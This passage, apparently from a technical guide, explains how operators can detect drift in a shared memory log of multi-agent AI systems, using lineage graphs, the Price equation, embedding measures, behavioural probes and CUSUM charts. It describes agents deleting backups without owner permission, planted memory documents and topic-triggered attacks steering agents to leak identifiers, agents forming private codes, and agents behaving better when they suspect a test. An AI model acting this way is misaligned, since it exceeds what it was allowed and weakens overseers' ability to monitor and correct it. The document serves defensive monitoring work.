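| Readers | Each session that loaded the entry, and in which version | Find the work it may have affected |
| Rejected and deleted entries | Competing entries about the same rule | Measure what the curator prefers |

The last row is easy to leave out. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that failed versions and rejected candidates are evidence of how a memory came to be shared. They also want a record of who approved each entry and which version it replaced. Their evidence comes from one running system, where three plausible but false entries stayed in an automatic memory file until an audit. That single case can't show that their approach works better than others, but rejected entries are still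 needed to calculate what share of strict entries survived, because the calculation requires knowing how many there were to begin with.

Agents that write to the log shouldn't be able to edit these records. The survey reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found no reports of protection against later changes, so an operator may have to add it.

### Building a lineage graph

An entry's lineage is the record of the earlier entries it came from. A lineage graph shows each entry as a point, with an arrow from each of its parents. When a curator merges five entries, the software can record all five parents automatically. *From Agent Traces to Trust* calls such a link "instrumented". An "inferred" link is a judgment made afterwards by a person or model, and a "declared" link is the agent's own report. Declared links are the weakest evidence, because an agent can cite an entry it didn't use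 or use one without mentioning it.

Most new entries come from agents rather than merges, and their parents are hard to identify when every agent must read the whole log. Software can record which entries were in an agent's context when it wrote a new one, but that record would include every entry in the log. If the log holds 100 entries and gains 1,000 new ones a day, counting every entry in context as a parent would add 100,000 links a day, few of them meaningful.

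The researchers behind *TerraLingua*, the simulation in which agents left texts on a grid, had a model infer the links. The method could be applied to a log with few changes:

1. For each text that an agent created or changed, the model received the text, the agent's reasoning, and what the agent could see and remember at the time.
2. It also received a list of earlier texts and could choose ancestors only from that list. It could choose several or none.
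3. An earlier text counted as an ancestor if the agent had reused, extended, modified or drawn inspiration from it.
4. The model gave each link a confidence from 0 to 1. The prompt reserved 0.7 and above for clear, direct relationships and 0.4 to 0.7 for plausible ones.
5. To measure the length of lines of descent, the researchers used only links with a confidence of at least 0.7.

Suppose an agent adds "resolve urgent faults without delay" to the goals file. The model might assign a confidence of 0.85 to the goal's link to "asking owners delays urgent work" and 0.5 to its link to a note about a payroll outage. With a threshold of 0.7, the graph would show only the first link.

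A low threshold for linking entries connects some that only share a topic, and a high one misses real links. Even a fairly good method that finds each true link 90% of the time, with independent misses, would recover all of a ten-link chain only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) shows how a fixed threshold can make this worse. The system stores each entry's parents and a weight for each link. In one test, Ouyang and Hou assumed a weight of 0.9 at the first step and a 30% fall at each further step, so the fifth link had a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 was low enough for one step, but chains of five steps needed 0.10. On the same assumption, *TerraLingua*'s threshold would lose the second link, at 0.63. Real scores may not fall like this, because the pattern was chosen for the test. But an operator should store every score and draw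 the graph at more than one threshold. A finding that appears at both 0.4 and 0.7 is safer than one that depends on the threshold. People should also check a sample of the links, since the confidence values are only a model's estimates.

A link shows where an idea probably came from, but finding out whether the entry changed what any agent did requires comparing the agents' behaviour with and without it.

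### Why some entries get copied more than others

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985) analyses how people choose what to copy from one another. The tendencies it describes include what researchers now usually call content bias, conformity bias and prestige bias. All three could affect which entries a curator keeps and which ones agents repeat.

Content bias means copying something because of its own qualities. A short, vivid entry about an outage may survive while a dull one about reply times disappears, even if the dull one is better supported. Brevity alone is an advantage in a log with limited space, so "restart at once" may outlast a longer version that includes the exceptions.

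Conformity bias means copying the majority more often than its share would justify. Suppose a curator settles each question about deletion by drawing three entries at random and adopting the majority view. If a share *p* of the entries are strict, the new share is

*p*′ = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

which turns 60% into 64.8%. After five rounds, 97% of the entries are strict. But if strict entries start at 40%, they fall to 3% over the same five rounds. Conformity can therefore protect a rule that most entries still support and quickly remove one that has slipped into the minority.

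Prestige bias means copying successful or admired individuals, even in matters unrelated to their success. An agent that fixed a serious payroll fault may know a lot about payroll software. If the curator also prefers that agent's opinion on when to ask owners, the opinion spreads because of the agent's skill with payroll software.

An operator can test a curator for these biases. To test for prestige bias, the operator submits the same entries with the authors' names swapped and checks whether the curator still favors the same names. To test for conformity bias, the operator changes how many existing entries agree with a new one. To test for content bias, the operator changes only the advice, not the author or the evidence.

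Cuadros and colleagues call any such policy for keeping entries a "selection regime". Automatic tests can select for measurable performance but not for good judgement, while human approval is slow and subject to the approver's biases. They point out that if a system has no stated policy, its default settings serve as one.

### When copying is random

Entries can also spread by chance. The Moran process, which biologists use to study populations of fixed size, gives a baseline for this. Suppose the log holds *N* entries. At each step, one entry is copied, and the copy replaces an entry chosen at random. The model assumes that copies are exact and that no new entries arrive.

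If every entry is equally likely to produce the copy, the descendants of any one entry eventually fill the whole log with probability 1/*N*. In a log of 100 places, that is 1%. If one entry and its descendants are *r* times as likely as the others to be copied, the probability is

(1 − 1/*r*) / (1 − 1/*r*^*N*)

With *N* = 100 and *r* = 1.05, a 5% copying advantage, this comes to 4.8%. With a 5% disadvantage, it is about 0.03%.

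An entry with the advantage still dies out about 95% of the time, so an operator who sees one permissive entry disappear learns very little about the curator. But agents that keep meeting the same slow owners will keep writing similar entries. If such an entry appears 50 times, and each one dies out or takes over before the next appears, the chance that at least one takes over is 91%, compared with 39% for a neutral entry.

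One family of entries will eventually fill the log even if nobody prefers it, so its dominance doesn't prove bias. The speed of the takeover is better evidence. In a log of 100 places, a neutral takeover needs 9,900 replacements on average, which is about 14 weeks at 100 replacements a day, so a family that fills the log in a week was probably favored. Real logs also constantly take in new entries, which makes a complete takeover less likely.

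### Separating curation from rewriting

A more sensitive test looks at many entries at once and asks whether the permissive ones survive more often. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, does this and also shows how much of a change comes from rewriting. Let *z* be 1 for an entry that loosens a limit in the charter and 0 for a strict one, and let *w* be the entry's chance of surviving curation. The change in the average of *z*, which is the share of permissive entries, is

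Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

where *w̄* is the average survival rate and Δ*z* is the average change that rewriting makes to a surviving entry. The first part, the covariance, is positive if permissive entries survive more often than strict ones. The second part is positive if rewriting makes surviving entries more permissive.

Suppose the log has 100 entries, of which 20 are permissive. In one round of curation, 90% of the permissive entries and 70% of the strict ones survive. The curator then rewrites the survivors, turning 3% of the strict ones permissive.

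| Stage | Permissive | Strict | Permissive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After curation | 18 | 56 | 24.3% |
| After rewriting | 19.7 | 54.3 | 26.6% |

The average survival rate is 0.74. The covariance is 0.18 − 0.74 × 0.20 = 0.032, and dividing it by 0.74 gives 0.043, a rise of 4.3 percentage points from curation. Rewriting changes 3% of 56 entries, or 1.68, and dividing that by the 74 survivors adds another 2.3 points.

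The two parts need different repairs. If curation causes most of the rise, the operator has to change what the curator keeps, for example by requiring approval before it deletes a limit. Asking it to quote conditions exactly would help with rewriting but wouldn't stop it from throwing strict entries away. The choice matters more over time. Suppose the curator refills the log after each round with copies of the survivors in proportion to their numbers, and no new entries arrive:

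| Repair | Permissive after 1 round | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 85% |
| Rewriting no longer loosens entries | 24.3% | 76% |
| Strict and permissive entries survive equally | 22.4% | 41% |

With these numbers, an operator who fixed only the rewriting would still have a log in which three quarters of the entries were permissive.

Other researchers have used the equation in similar settings. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies it to the rules of online communities, and *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* applies it to what people write together. The first paper calls the second part of the equation "stochastic", or random. That label could mislead if applied to a log, because a single curator may loosen entries in the same way every night.

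Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, also warns against assuming that selection is the main reason features of a culture look well designed. Those features may owe more to the way people change ideas as they pass them on. This is a reason to measure both selection and the changes agents make to entries before choosing a repair.

*Price's equation made clear* explains that the second part collects everything that isn't a change in frequency, so with a real log it would also include labelling mistakes. In the example, rewriting changed fewer than two entries, and a careless reviewer could easily mislabel that many, so an operator would need to add up several rounds before trusting the 2.3 points. The first part can mislead too. The equation gives the same result whether permissive entries survive more often because they are shorter or because the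 curator dislikes strict rules.

Merged entries are another difficulty. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* explains that the standard Price equation gives each offspring a single parent. When a curator merges five entries into one, the operator can credit each parent with a fifth of the result, but this is a convention and should stay the same from round to round.

New entries have no parents, so the operator has to count them separately. If agents fill the 26 empty places and 40% of their entries are permissive, the permissive share of the log rises from 26.6% to about 30%. Changing the curator would not prevent that part of the rise, because it comes from what agents write.

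### Measuring changes in the text

Sorting entries into strict and permissive takes judgement, so operators may prefer a measure that software can calculate. The most common one uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, *E*, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. For today's log *L*ₜ and the approved log *L*₀, the cosine measure of drift that Lam and colleagues proposed is

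*δ* = 1 − *E*(*L*ₜ) · *E*(*L*₀) / (‖*E*(*L*ₜ)‖ ‖*E*(*L*₀)‖)

The cosine distance between two embeddings is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Lam and colleagues illustrate drift with a user who likes "mild spicy food". Repeated summaries turn this into a love of very spicy food, and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings. But every version describes someone who likes spicy food, so the distance between their embeddings could be quite small.

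A crude embedding that only counts words shows why a missing "not" is so hard to detect. Take the entry "do not delete backups without asking the owner", which has eight different words. If a curator drops "not", the seven remaining words all match, and the distance is

1 − 7 / √(8 × 7) ≈ 0.06

"Get permission from the owner before removing saved copies" gives the same advice as the original but shares only the words "the" and "owner" with it, so the distance is 1 − 2 / √(8 × 9), or about 0.76. By this measure, the harmless rewording is about 12 times as large a change as the one that reverses the rule.

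Modern embedding models recognise that "removing" and "deleting" are similar, so they handle rewording much better, but they still have trouble with "not". *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared sentences with their paraphrases and their negated versions, and most of the models it tested failed to place the paraphrase much closer to the original. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives the example of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school", which contradict each other but get similar embeddings. The paper describes retraining embedding models on examples of negation and hedging to make them more sensitive to both. Such a model would be better for tracking log entries, since curators also tend to drop expressions of doubt.

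Two studies of models that match text with images or sound help explain the problem. In *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. The embedding reflected the negation, but the similarity score made poor use of it. If both embeddings have length 1, a move of 0.31 puts them at a cosine distance of only 0.31² / 2, or about 0.05. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) found that its models captured which sounds a text mentioned better than they captured which of those sounds it ruled out. If text models do the same, "clear the cache but not the backups" and "clear the backups but not the cache" could look almost identical.

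The change is even smaller when an operator embeds the whole log. Suppose the log's embedding is the average of 100 entry embeddings and has a length of 0.8. If one entry's embedding moves by 0.31, the average moves by 0.0031, and the distance grows by less than 0.00001. An operator should therefore use the lineage record to compare each entry with its own parents.

Counting permissions and prohibitions is simpler and catches some changes that embeddings miss. Software can count phrases such as "may" and "no need to" against "must not", "never" and "ask first". It can also flag every rewrite that loses a word such as "not", "unless", "except", "only" or "until". Many of the flagged rewrites will be harmless, but a person can check them quickly. The counts are less useful for an entry such as "asking owners delays urgent work", which neither permits nor forbids anything.

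A claim-by-claim comparison with the charter takes more effort. A model splits each entry into single claims and decides whether the charter supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each one. Lam and colleagues propose a similar but untested check that would reject any update that contradicts a protected set of core facts, and they acknowledge that strict filtering could also block legitimate changes. The more serious gap for a log is that "asking owners delays urgent work" would pass, because it doesn't contradict "ask the owner before deleting data". The model therefore needs another category for claims that make a rule look burdensome or unnecessary.

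Diversity measures show whether the log is depending on fewer sources over time. One such measure is the chance that two entries drawn at random belong to the same family in the lineage graph. With 20 families of five entries each, the chance is 5%. If one family grows to 60 entries and eight families of five remain, it is 38%. Some loss of diversity is normal. In a Moran model with 100 entries, random copying alone lowers the chance that two entries come from different families by about 2% for every 100 replacements.

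Agents can produce new entries without building on one another's work. In *TerraLingua*, a version with plentiful food produced a larger share of highly novel texts than the main version (1.06% compared with 0.21%), but its longest lines of descent were shorter, averaging 102 steps instead of 175. An operator who tracked only novelty would miss that difference.

The measures respond very differently to the same edits. The table shows what one might expect if the log starts with "do not delete backups without asking the owner":

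| Change to the log | Embedding distance | Permission and prohibition counts | Comparison with the charter | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" disappears | Very small | One prohibition fewer | Contradiction | No change |
| Same rule in new words | Small to moderate | May wrongly show a loss | No conflict | No change |
| "Unless the fault is urgent" added | Small | May show no change | Exception missing from the charter | No change |
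| 40 true entries about slow owners added | Moderate | Little change | No contradiction | Falls if they share a source |

No single column is enough, and the 40 true entries are hard to judge by any of them. These measures work best for deciding which entries a person should read and which changes to test on the agents.

### Shorthand that outsiders misread

All of these measures depend on words in the log having their usual meanings. *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) showed that agents can develop a private language while cooperating on an ordinary task, even with no reason to hide what they are doing.

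In their experiment, one agent could see a fictional alien's symptoms and treat it, while its partner had the treatment instructions. Each character they sent took one second. Some pairs had 2,000 seconds per round and others had 150. Some pairs could also talk freely between rounds, in a "postmortem" about what had gone wrong. The researchers ran 120 trials of 15 rounds each with GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

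Pairs kept to English when they had plenty of time, but often agreed on codes when they had little time and a postmortem. One GPT 5.4 pair used "@L12gA" as an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. The researchers measured the messages' perplexity, or how poorly an older model of English text predicted them. It averaged 320 with ample time and no postmortem, and 1,700 with little time and a postmortem. Two weaker open-weight models didn't develop codes of their own.

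The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten rounds of messages and actions but none of the postmortems. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, though the results varied widely. The success rate rose from 85% for the original pair to 97% with a newcomer for one GPT 5.4 code, but fell from 94% to 55% for one Opus 4.7 code. Even Llama 3.3, which had invented no code, could partly learn one from Sonnet 4.6. Newcomers also asked their partners what terms meant, with messages as short as "P7?".

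A shared log has both conditions that encouraged these codes. Agents use it to discuss what went wrong, and limited space gives them a reason to be brief. The pressure to develop a code is probably weaker, because an extra word rarely causes a task to fail, and each new session has to understand the entries without having taken part in earlier discussions. No experiment has shown that a reflection log produces a private language. If one did appear, later agents might learn it more easily than the operator, since they would see the terms used alongside the work.

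An operator would notice "@L12gA" at once, but ordinary words with a special meaning would be harder to catch. Suppose agents start to write "standard cleanup" to mean deleting old backups without asking. The phrase doesn't state a permission or contradict the charter, its perplexity is low, and a human reviewer would probably approve it.

To find such terms, the operator can ask two agents to write out the same entry in full, including what it allows and when to ask first. One agent has loaded the log and recent transcripts, and the other has seen only the entry. If the first describes deleting backups and the second describes emptying a temporary folder, the entry contains a phrase that needs a definition. The operator can also require agents to define every abbreviation and named procedure in the log, and check the definitions against what agents did in the transcripts.

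## Testing behaviour with and without the log

An operator can give one model the same jobs with different versions of the log and count how often it breaks a limit. This can reveal changes that measures of the log's text miss. For example, the phrase "standard cleanup" may look harmless to a reviewer, but an agent that takes it to mean deleting old backups without asking will delete them on a test server too.

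### Writing the probes

The operator bases the probes on the charter, listing the goals that conflict with each limit. The requirement to ask owners before deleting data conflicts with the goal of restoring a service quickly, and might also conflict with a target for free disk space or an instruction not to wake people at night. The operator turns each conflict into several scenarios on a copy of a server, with invented data and working tools, so that an agent can delete something.

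Scenarios should vary in how much pressure they put on agents to act without asking. If the owner replies within five minutes, nearly every agent will ask, so the test can't detect a slight drop in their willingness to ask. If the owner takes two hours to reply and the payroll is due in one, perhaps 2% of agents will go ahead without asking even with the approved log, and a small change in how they weigh delay can then show up as a change in that percentage.

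An operator, like Al-Tawaha and colleagues, needs both hard probes and probes drawn at random from ordinary work. The hard probes detect a change early, and the random ones better show how often it would matter. A few probes should also describe an owner who has already agreed, to catch agents that have become too cautious.

### Three versions of the log, one model

The operator runs every probe with no log, with the log as last approved and with today's log, keeping the model, instructions and tools the same. The table shows how to read the results if agents delete without asking in these shares of runs:

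| No log | Approved log | Today's log | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 11% | Changes to the log since approval |
| 2% | 11% | 11% | Something the operator approved |
| 11% | 11% | 11% | The model or its instructions |
| 11% | 2% | 11% | The loss of an entry that made agents stricter |

Only the first and last rows show drift, which is a difference between the approved log and today's. Without the first column, an operator would probably look for a harmful new entry in both cases, but the problem in the last row is a missing entry.

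Answers also vary between runs for reasons unrelated to memory. *ConMem* (2026) accounts for this by generating two answers that differ only in whether the model had the memory. A separate check then tests whether the model used the memory in substance and whether the answer changed because of it. Unless both are true, the memory counts as neutral, even if one answer is better than the other. An operator can also run the test twice with the approved log and treat any difference between the two sets of results as noise.

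### Scoring what agents do

The score should depend on what happened to the server. In the full-disk probe, it should depend on whether a delete command ran before the owner answered. An agent may have deleted the backups even if it explains that the files were temporary or that it would normally have asked. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested file-based agents, none ever pointed out that its actions were unsafe, so searching their explanations for doubts would have turned up nothing.

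Software can score the probes if each one has a clearly worse action. Dabas and colleagues used fixed rules to check whether a critical setting had changed, for example from "comprehensive" validation to "quick". But fixed rules miss violations that take an unexpected form. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted documents that looked like company policy in a store shared by three reporting agents. The documents led agents to put customer or patient identifiers in reports that weren't supposed to contain them. A search for the names of the forbidden fields found violations in 19% of outputs, while a judge model found them in 88%, because a report can include an identifier without naming the field.

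An operator who uses a judge model should check its scores against a simpler measure. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for changes in a model's behaviour over long coding sessions, uses a judge to score some probes and also tests whether the model still follows a simple output format, which can be checked without a judge. If both measures change together, the change is less likely to be an error in the judge's scoring.

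Explanations are still worth keeping because they can help locate an entry. In 59 of 65 cases, the agent that Ahad and colleagues studied most closely cited the planted document in its reasoning before following it. In the other six, it followed the document without mentioning it.

### How many probes it takes

To tell a violation rate of *p*₁ from a rate of *p*₂, the operator needs about this many runs with each version of the log:

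*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. For rates of 2% and 5%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) / 0.0009 ≈ 585

The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Rate with the approved log | Rate with today's log | Runs with each version |
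|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 114 |
| 2% | 5% | 585 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,820 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2,930 |

Most published tests are far smaller. Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked 40 questions at each checkpoint, so a single violation moved the rate by 2.5 percentage points. That sample was large enough to show the large increases they found on hard questions, but too small to distinguish a violation rate of 2% from one of 5%.

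If all 585 runs used one scenario, they would show only how agents behave in that scenario. To learn how agents treat deletion in general, the operator might run 60 scenarios about ten times each. The operator can do less testing by running the tests without any log only after a model upgrade or when something looks wrong.

Scoring mistakes further raise the number of runs needed. The judge Al-Tawaha and colleagues used agreed with people on about 91% of 855 pairs, which is good enough for large effects but poor for rare events. If a judge gets 5% of safe runs and 5% of violations wrong, true violation rates of 2% and 5% appear as 6.8% and 9.5%, and the operator needs about 1,600 runs with each version instead of 585.

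Even if agents commit no violations in 300 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 1%. If a tenth of the collective's 1,000 daily tasks involve deleting data, that rate would mean about one unauthorised deletion a day.

Sequential tests reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether a change has made an agent worse, gives the example of checking that an agent still passes 90% of its tests and hasn't fallen to 80%. A test of fixed size needs about 109 runs, while a sequential one needs about 52 on average if the agent hasn't changed. Sequential tests suit a decision about one new version of the log, but a running score is more useful for a log that changes every night.

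### A running score for violations

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small pieces of evidence over time. Hospitals use it to notice when a complication or death rate starts to rise. *S*ₜ is the score after probe *t*, and *W*ₜ is what that probe adds:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *W*ₜ)

The values of *W* depend on the normal violation rate and on the rate the operator wants to detect. With the formulas in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, rates of 2% and 5% give

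violation: log(0.05 / 0.02) = +0.916

pass: log(0.95 / 0.98) = −0.031

It therefore takes about 30 passes to cancel one violation. If the alarm is set at 4, five violations close together will trigger it, but three alone will not.

When the true rate is 5%, the score rises by an average of 0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.031, or about 0.016 per probe. Dividing 4 by this gives roughly 250 probes before the alarm. The true average is a little lower, about 205, because passes can't push the score below zero. At 50 probes a night, the operator would learn of the increased rate after about four nights.

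While the true rate stays at 2%, the score tends to fall, but a few violations occasionally cluster by chance and trigger a false alarm. This happens about once every 5,700 probes, or every 16 weeks at 50 probes a night. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, describes choosing the alarm level as a balance between fast detection and few false alarms. Raising the alarm level from 4 to 5 would reduce false alarms to roughly one every 16,000 probes, but a real rise would take about 270 probes to detect.

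False alarms become much more common if the operator underestimates the normal rate of violations. If agents with the approved log break the rule 3% of the time instead of the assumed 2%, the chart gives a false alarm roughly every 900 probes. A baseline of 585 runs can't rule out a 3% rate, because 12 violations in 585 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1.1% to 3.6%. It's worth doing 2,000 or more runs with the approved log before starting the chart.

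False alarms also add up when each limit has its own chart. With 20 charts and 50 probes a night on each, the operator should expect a false alarm about every six days. An alarm is therefore a reason to run a fresh set of probes with both logs, but it does not by itself prove drift.

Detecting a sudden collapse takes few probes, but they need to be frequent. If agents start to break the rule half the time, the chart reaches 4 after about ten probes. But an operator who runs 350 probes every Monday could miss a collapse that night for a week, while agents carry out about 7,000 tasks. Running 50 a night instead would reveal it by Tuesday night. The customer-service agent that learned to give refunds changed within ten rounds, and Ahad and colleagues found that the planted documents had reached their full effect by the fifth session, their first check after the start. The best time to test is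 just after the curator finishes, before the day's sessions load the new version.

### Holdout agents on live work

Probes cover only the situations that someone thought to write down. To see whether the log changes how agents behave in real work, the operator can keep some agents off it and compare them with the rest. The comparison has to cover the same weeks for both groups, because the work changes over time. In the test with Enron emails, even the agent without memory committed more violations as the company approached collapse.

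Suppose five of the 50 maintenance agents are holdouts and a tenth of all tasks involve deleting data. The holdouts then handle ten deletion tasks a day, and the other agents handle 90. The operator needs about 220 deletion tasks from the holdouts, which takes around three weeks, to distinguish a 2% violation rate among them from a 5% rate among the others. This is too slow to catch a collapse, but the operator can still use the comparison to check whether the probes reflect live work.

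The two groups can easily end up with different jobs. A dispatcher might send urgent faults to the agents that know the servers best, and those are the agents with the log. The operator should assign jobs at random and also adjust the score for each job's difficulty. *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* describes a version of the chart that adjusts for each patient's initial risk of dying.

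If agents normally skip the question in 1% of routine jobs and 10% of urgent ones, and the operator wants to detect a rise of 2.5 times in the odds of skipping it, the weights become:

| Job | Violation adds | Pass subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, 1% | 0.901 | 0.015 |
| Urgent, 10% | 0.777 | 0.140 |

A pass on an urgent job now counts about nine times as much as a pass on a routine one, so a busy month with many urgent faults doesn't raise the score by itself.

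Holdouts can also pick up habits without reading the log. Another agent might leave a script on a server that deletes old backups, and a holdout might run it. This makes the two groups look more alike, so the measured difference probably understates the log's effect. Giving holdouts their own servers would prevent this but would make their tasks different again. Holdouts with no log may also make mistakes because they lack useful facts about the servers. The operator can give some of them a frozen copy of the approved log to distinguish these mistakes from drift.

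### When the log's effect looks like a fault in the model

When an agent deletes a customer's data, existing diagnostic methods can wrongly attribute the failure to the model. Ahad and colleagues applied three such methods to the session records of 64 failures that their planted documents had caused. One method attributed all 64 to the model, another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to memory, and the third gave an ambiguous result every time.

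They also argue that no method could reliably tell from session records alone whether a bad log entry or a faulty model caused the behaviour. Any record a sound model produces after reading a bad entry could also have come from a faulty model with a clean memory. An operator who wrongly blames the model might retrain or replace it and leave the bad entry for the next model to read.

The result doesn't show how often this happens in practice. All 64 failures had the same cause, so a method that always blamed the model would have scored zero here but perfectly on failures the model did cause. The agents ran on five fairly small models, and the researchers wrote or selected the documents to look like genuine policy. Honest log entries may leave more obvious traces, but the argument about session records applies to them too.

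The operator can test whether the log caused a behaviour by changing the memory and running the same job again. Ahad and colleagues removed one entry at a time, starting with those that agents retrieved most often, until the violation stopped. They repeated each run and took the majority result. The method identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 attacks where they could reproduce the violation. It flagged no entry in 14 harmless cases, although with so few cases the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 19%.

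In the three attacks it missed, one model kept putting patient identifiers in its reports after the planted document was gone. Ahad and colleagues attribute this to the clinical vocabulary in earlier outputs, which the system had saved to the same store. The same could happen with a shared log. If agents have written 30 entries influenced by the entry "asking owners delays urgent work", removing that entry may change very little.

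### Finding the entries responsible

Removing entries one at a time is slow with a long log, so the operator could test half the entries at once instead. Suppose today's log has 1,024 entries, and agents break the rule on 11% of probes with it and on 2% with the approved log. The operator runs the probes with only half of today's entries. If the rate is still 11%, the entry responsible is in that half, and if it's 2%, the entry is in the other half. Splitting the half with the problem and repeating the test narrows the log to a single entry in ten rounds.

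Each round has to be very reliable, because one wrong result sends the rest of the search to the wrong half of the entries. To have a 90% chance of getting all ten rounds right, the operator needs to be right about 99% of the time in each. That takes roughly 150 probes a round, or 1,500 in total, compared with more than 150,000 for testing every entry separately. Because a shorter log can change behaviour by itself, the operator should replace removed entries with neutral ones.

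Halving fails when entries have an effect only in combination. Suppose one entry reads "temporary files need no permission" and another reads "backups older than 30 days are temporary files". Together they allow an agent to delete an old backup without asking, though neither does so alone. The first split puts them in different halves about half the time. Both halves then pass the probes, which leaves no failing half to split further. Removing single entries from the full log works better here, because removing either of the two stops the violations.

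Removing a single entry doesn't reveal its harm when another entry does the same damage. If agents break the rule 11% of the time after reading either entry or both, removing one leaves the rate at 11%, and each entry looks harmless. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *MeClear* that this holds for any group of interchangeable harmful memories. Their solution uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players.

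To calculate it, the operator starts with an empty log, adds the entries in random order and records how much the violation rate changes with each one. With two interchangeable entries, whichever comes first raises the rate by 9 points and the second adds nothing. Averaged over many random orders, each is responsible for 4.5 points:

½ × 9 + ½ × 0 = 4.5

Yang and colleagues tested this on questions about long conversations, planting false memories among the five the agent received. In 285 cases, two planted memories led to the same mistake. Removing one memory at a time identified 12% of these planted memories and restored the right answer in 6% of cases. Averaging over 16 random orders identified 83% and restored the right answer in 68%. An agent's choice about when to ask an owner is harder to score than these factual questions, which had known answers.

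The averaging would still work poorly with 40 entries about slow owners. If any one of them were enough to raise the rate by 9 points, each would be credited with only 0.2 points, too little to detect with any reasonable number of probes. The operator should instead use the lineage record to find entries with a common source or subject and remove the whole group at once. If the rate then falls to 2%, the group is responsible for the increase.

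### Predicting an entry's effect with DriftGuard

Rerunning a job before every live action takes too long. Pan and colleagues designed DriftGuard to learn from such reruns in advance and then estimate a memory's effect before the agent acts.

The training data came from the paired runs described earlier, in which a model had rewritten one memory to take out the suspected harmful instruction while keeping its useful facts. The memory's drift score consists of four yes-or-no answers:

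1. Did the agent's next action change?
2. Did an attack that had succeeded now fail?
3. Did a policy violation disappear?
4. Did a failed task now succeed?

The researchers repeated each pair of runs three times and took the majority answer to each question. They then trained a fairly small model to predict the four answers from the information the agent has before it acts. If any predicted probability is above a threshold, a larger model rewrites the memory.

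Finding harmful memories was still difficult. On three benchmarks with agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, DriftGuard caught 55% to 73% of them when allowed to wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 5 with examples in its prompt, caught 40% to 56%. On the hardest benchmark, about 41 of every 1,000 memories were harmful, so DriftGuard would catch 23 of them and wrongly flag 96 harmless ones.

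DriftGuard did much better as a defence. On one benchmark, an attack that stays inactive until a sensitive topic comes up succeeded in 77% of tasks without a defence and 3% with DriftGuard. The share of tasks the agent completed rose from 12% to 56%. But when the threshold was so low that DriftGuard rewrote nearly every memory, agents completed far fewer tasks. DriftGuard added about 1.5 seconds to each task, while rerunning the task for every memory took roughly 20 times as long.

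These results are good evidence that a model can learn to recognise planted memories from their effects. They are much weaker evidence about a log full of honest entries. Pan and colleagues changed one memory at a time and acknowledge that this misses interactions. If 40 entries each did the same damage, changing any one of them would make little difference, so all 40 would go into the training data as harmless. An operator could train a similar model on violations of the charter, but would need to change groups of entries as well as single ones.

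### How these tests can mislead

A probe can end up in the log if the agent writes its usual entry after the test, or if the curator reads the transcript along with those from live work. Later agents could then load a note explaining how to handle a full disk on that server, and the probe would measure whether they had read the note. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this by running their questions on read-only copies of the memory. Maintenance agents must write entries, so their copies should accept entries that the operator then discards. The operator can also put a unique string in every probe and search the live log for it. If a probe has leaked, the operator can run a replacement on the approved log, which is still available, and get a baseline the same day.

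Nothing fully solves the problem of agents recognising a test. An agent might notice that a server has no real users and behave better than it would on a live job. If this happens equally with both logs, the measured rates of bad behaviour will be too low, but a difference between the logs could still appear. It's worse if today's log contains a warning such as "servers with new accounts are usually exercises", since agents given that log would then behave well because they suspect a test. Probes based on past live jobs, with realistic names and histories, are harder to recognise. The operator can also compare results on the probes with results on similar live jobs. If agents skip the question on 2% of probes but 6% of comparable live jobs, good results on the probes aren't reliable evidence that agents behave well in live work.

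A model upgrade requires a new baseline, new weights and a chart restarted at zero. Providers may also change a hosted model or its tools without notice. Including some runs with the approved log every night helps avoid blaming the current log for such a change, because a change in the model would affect runs with either version. If the rate rises from 2% to 5% with both logs, the current log isn't the cause. Changes to the judge need checking too, so a new judge should score a sample of old transcripts before anyone compares its results with earlier ones.

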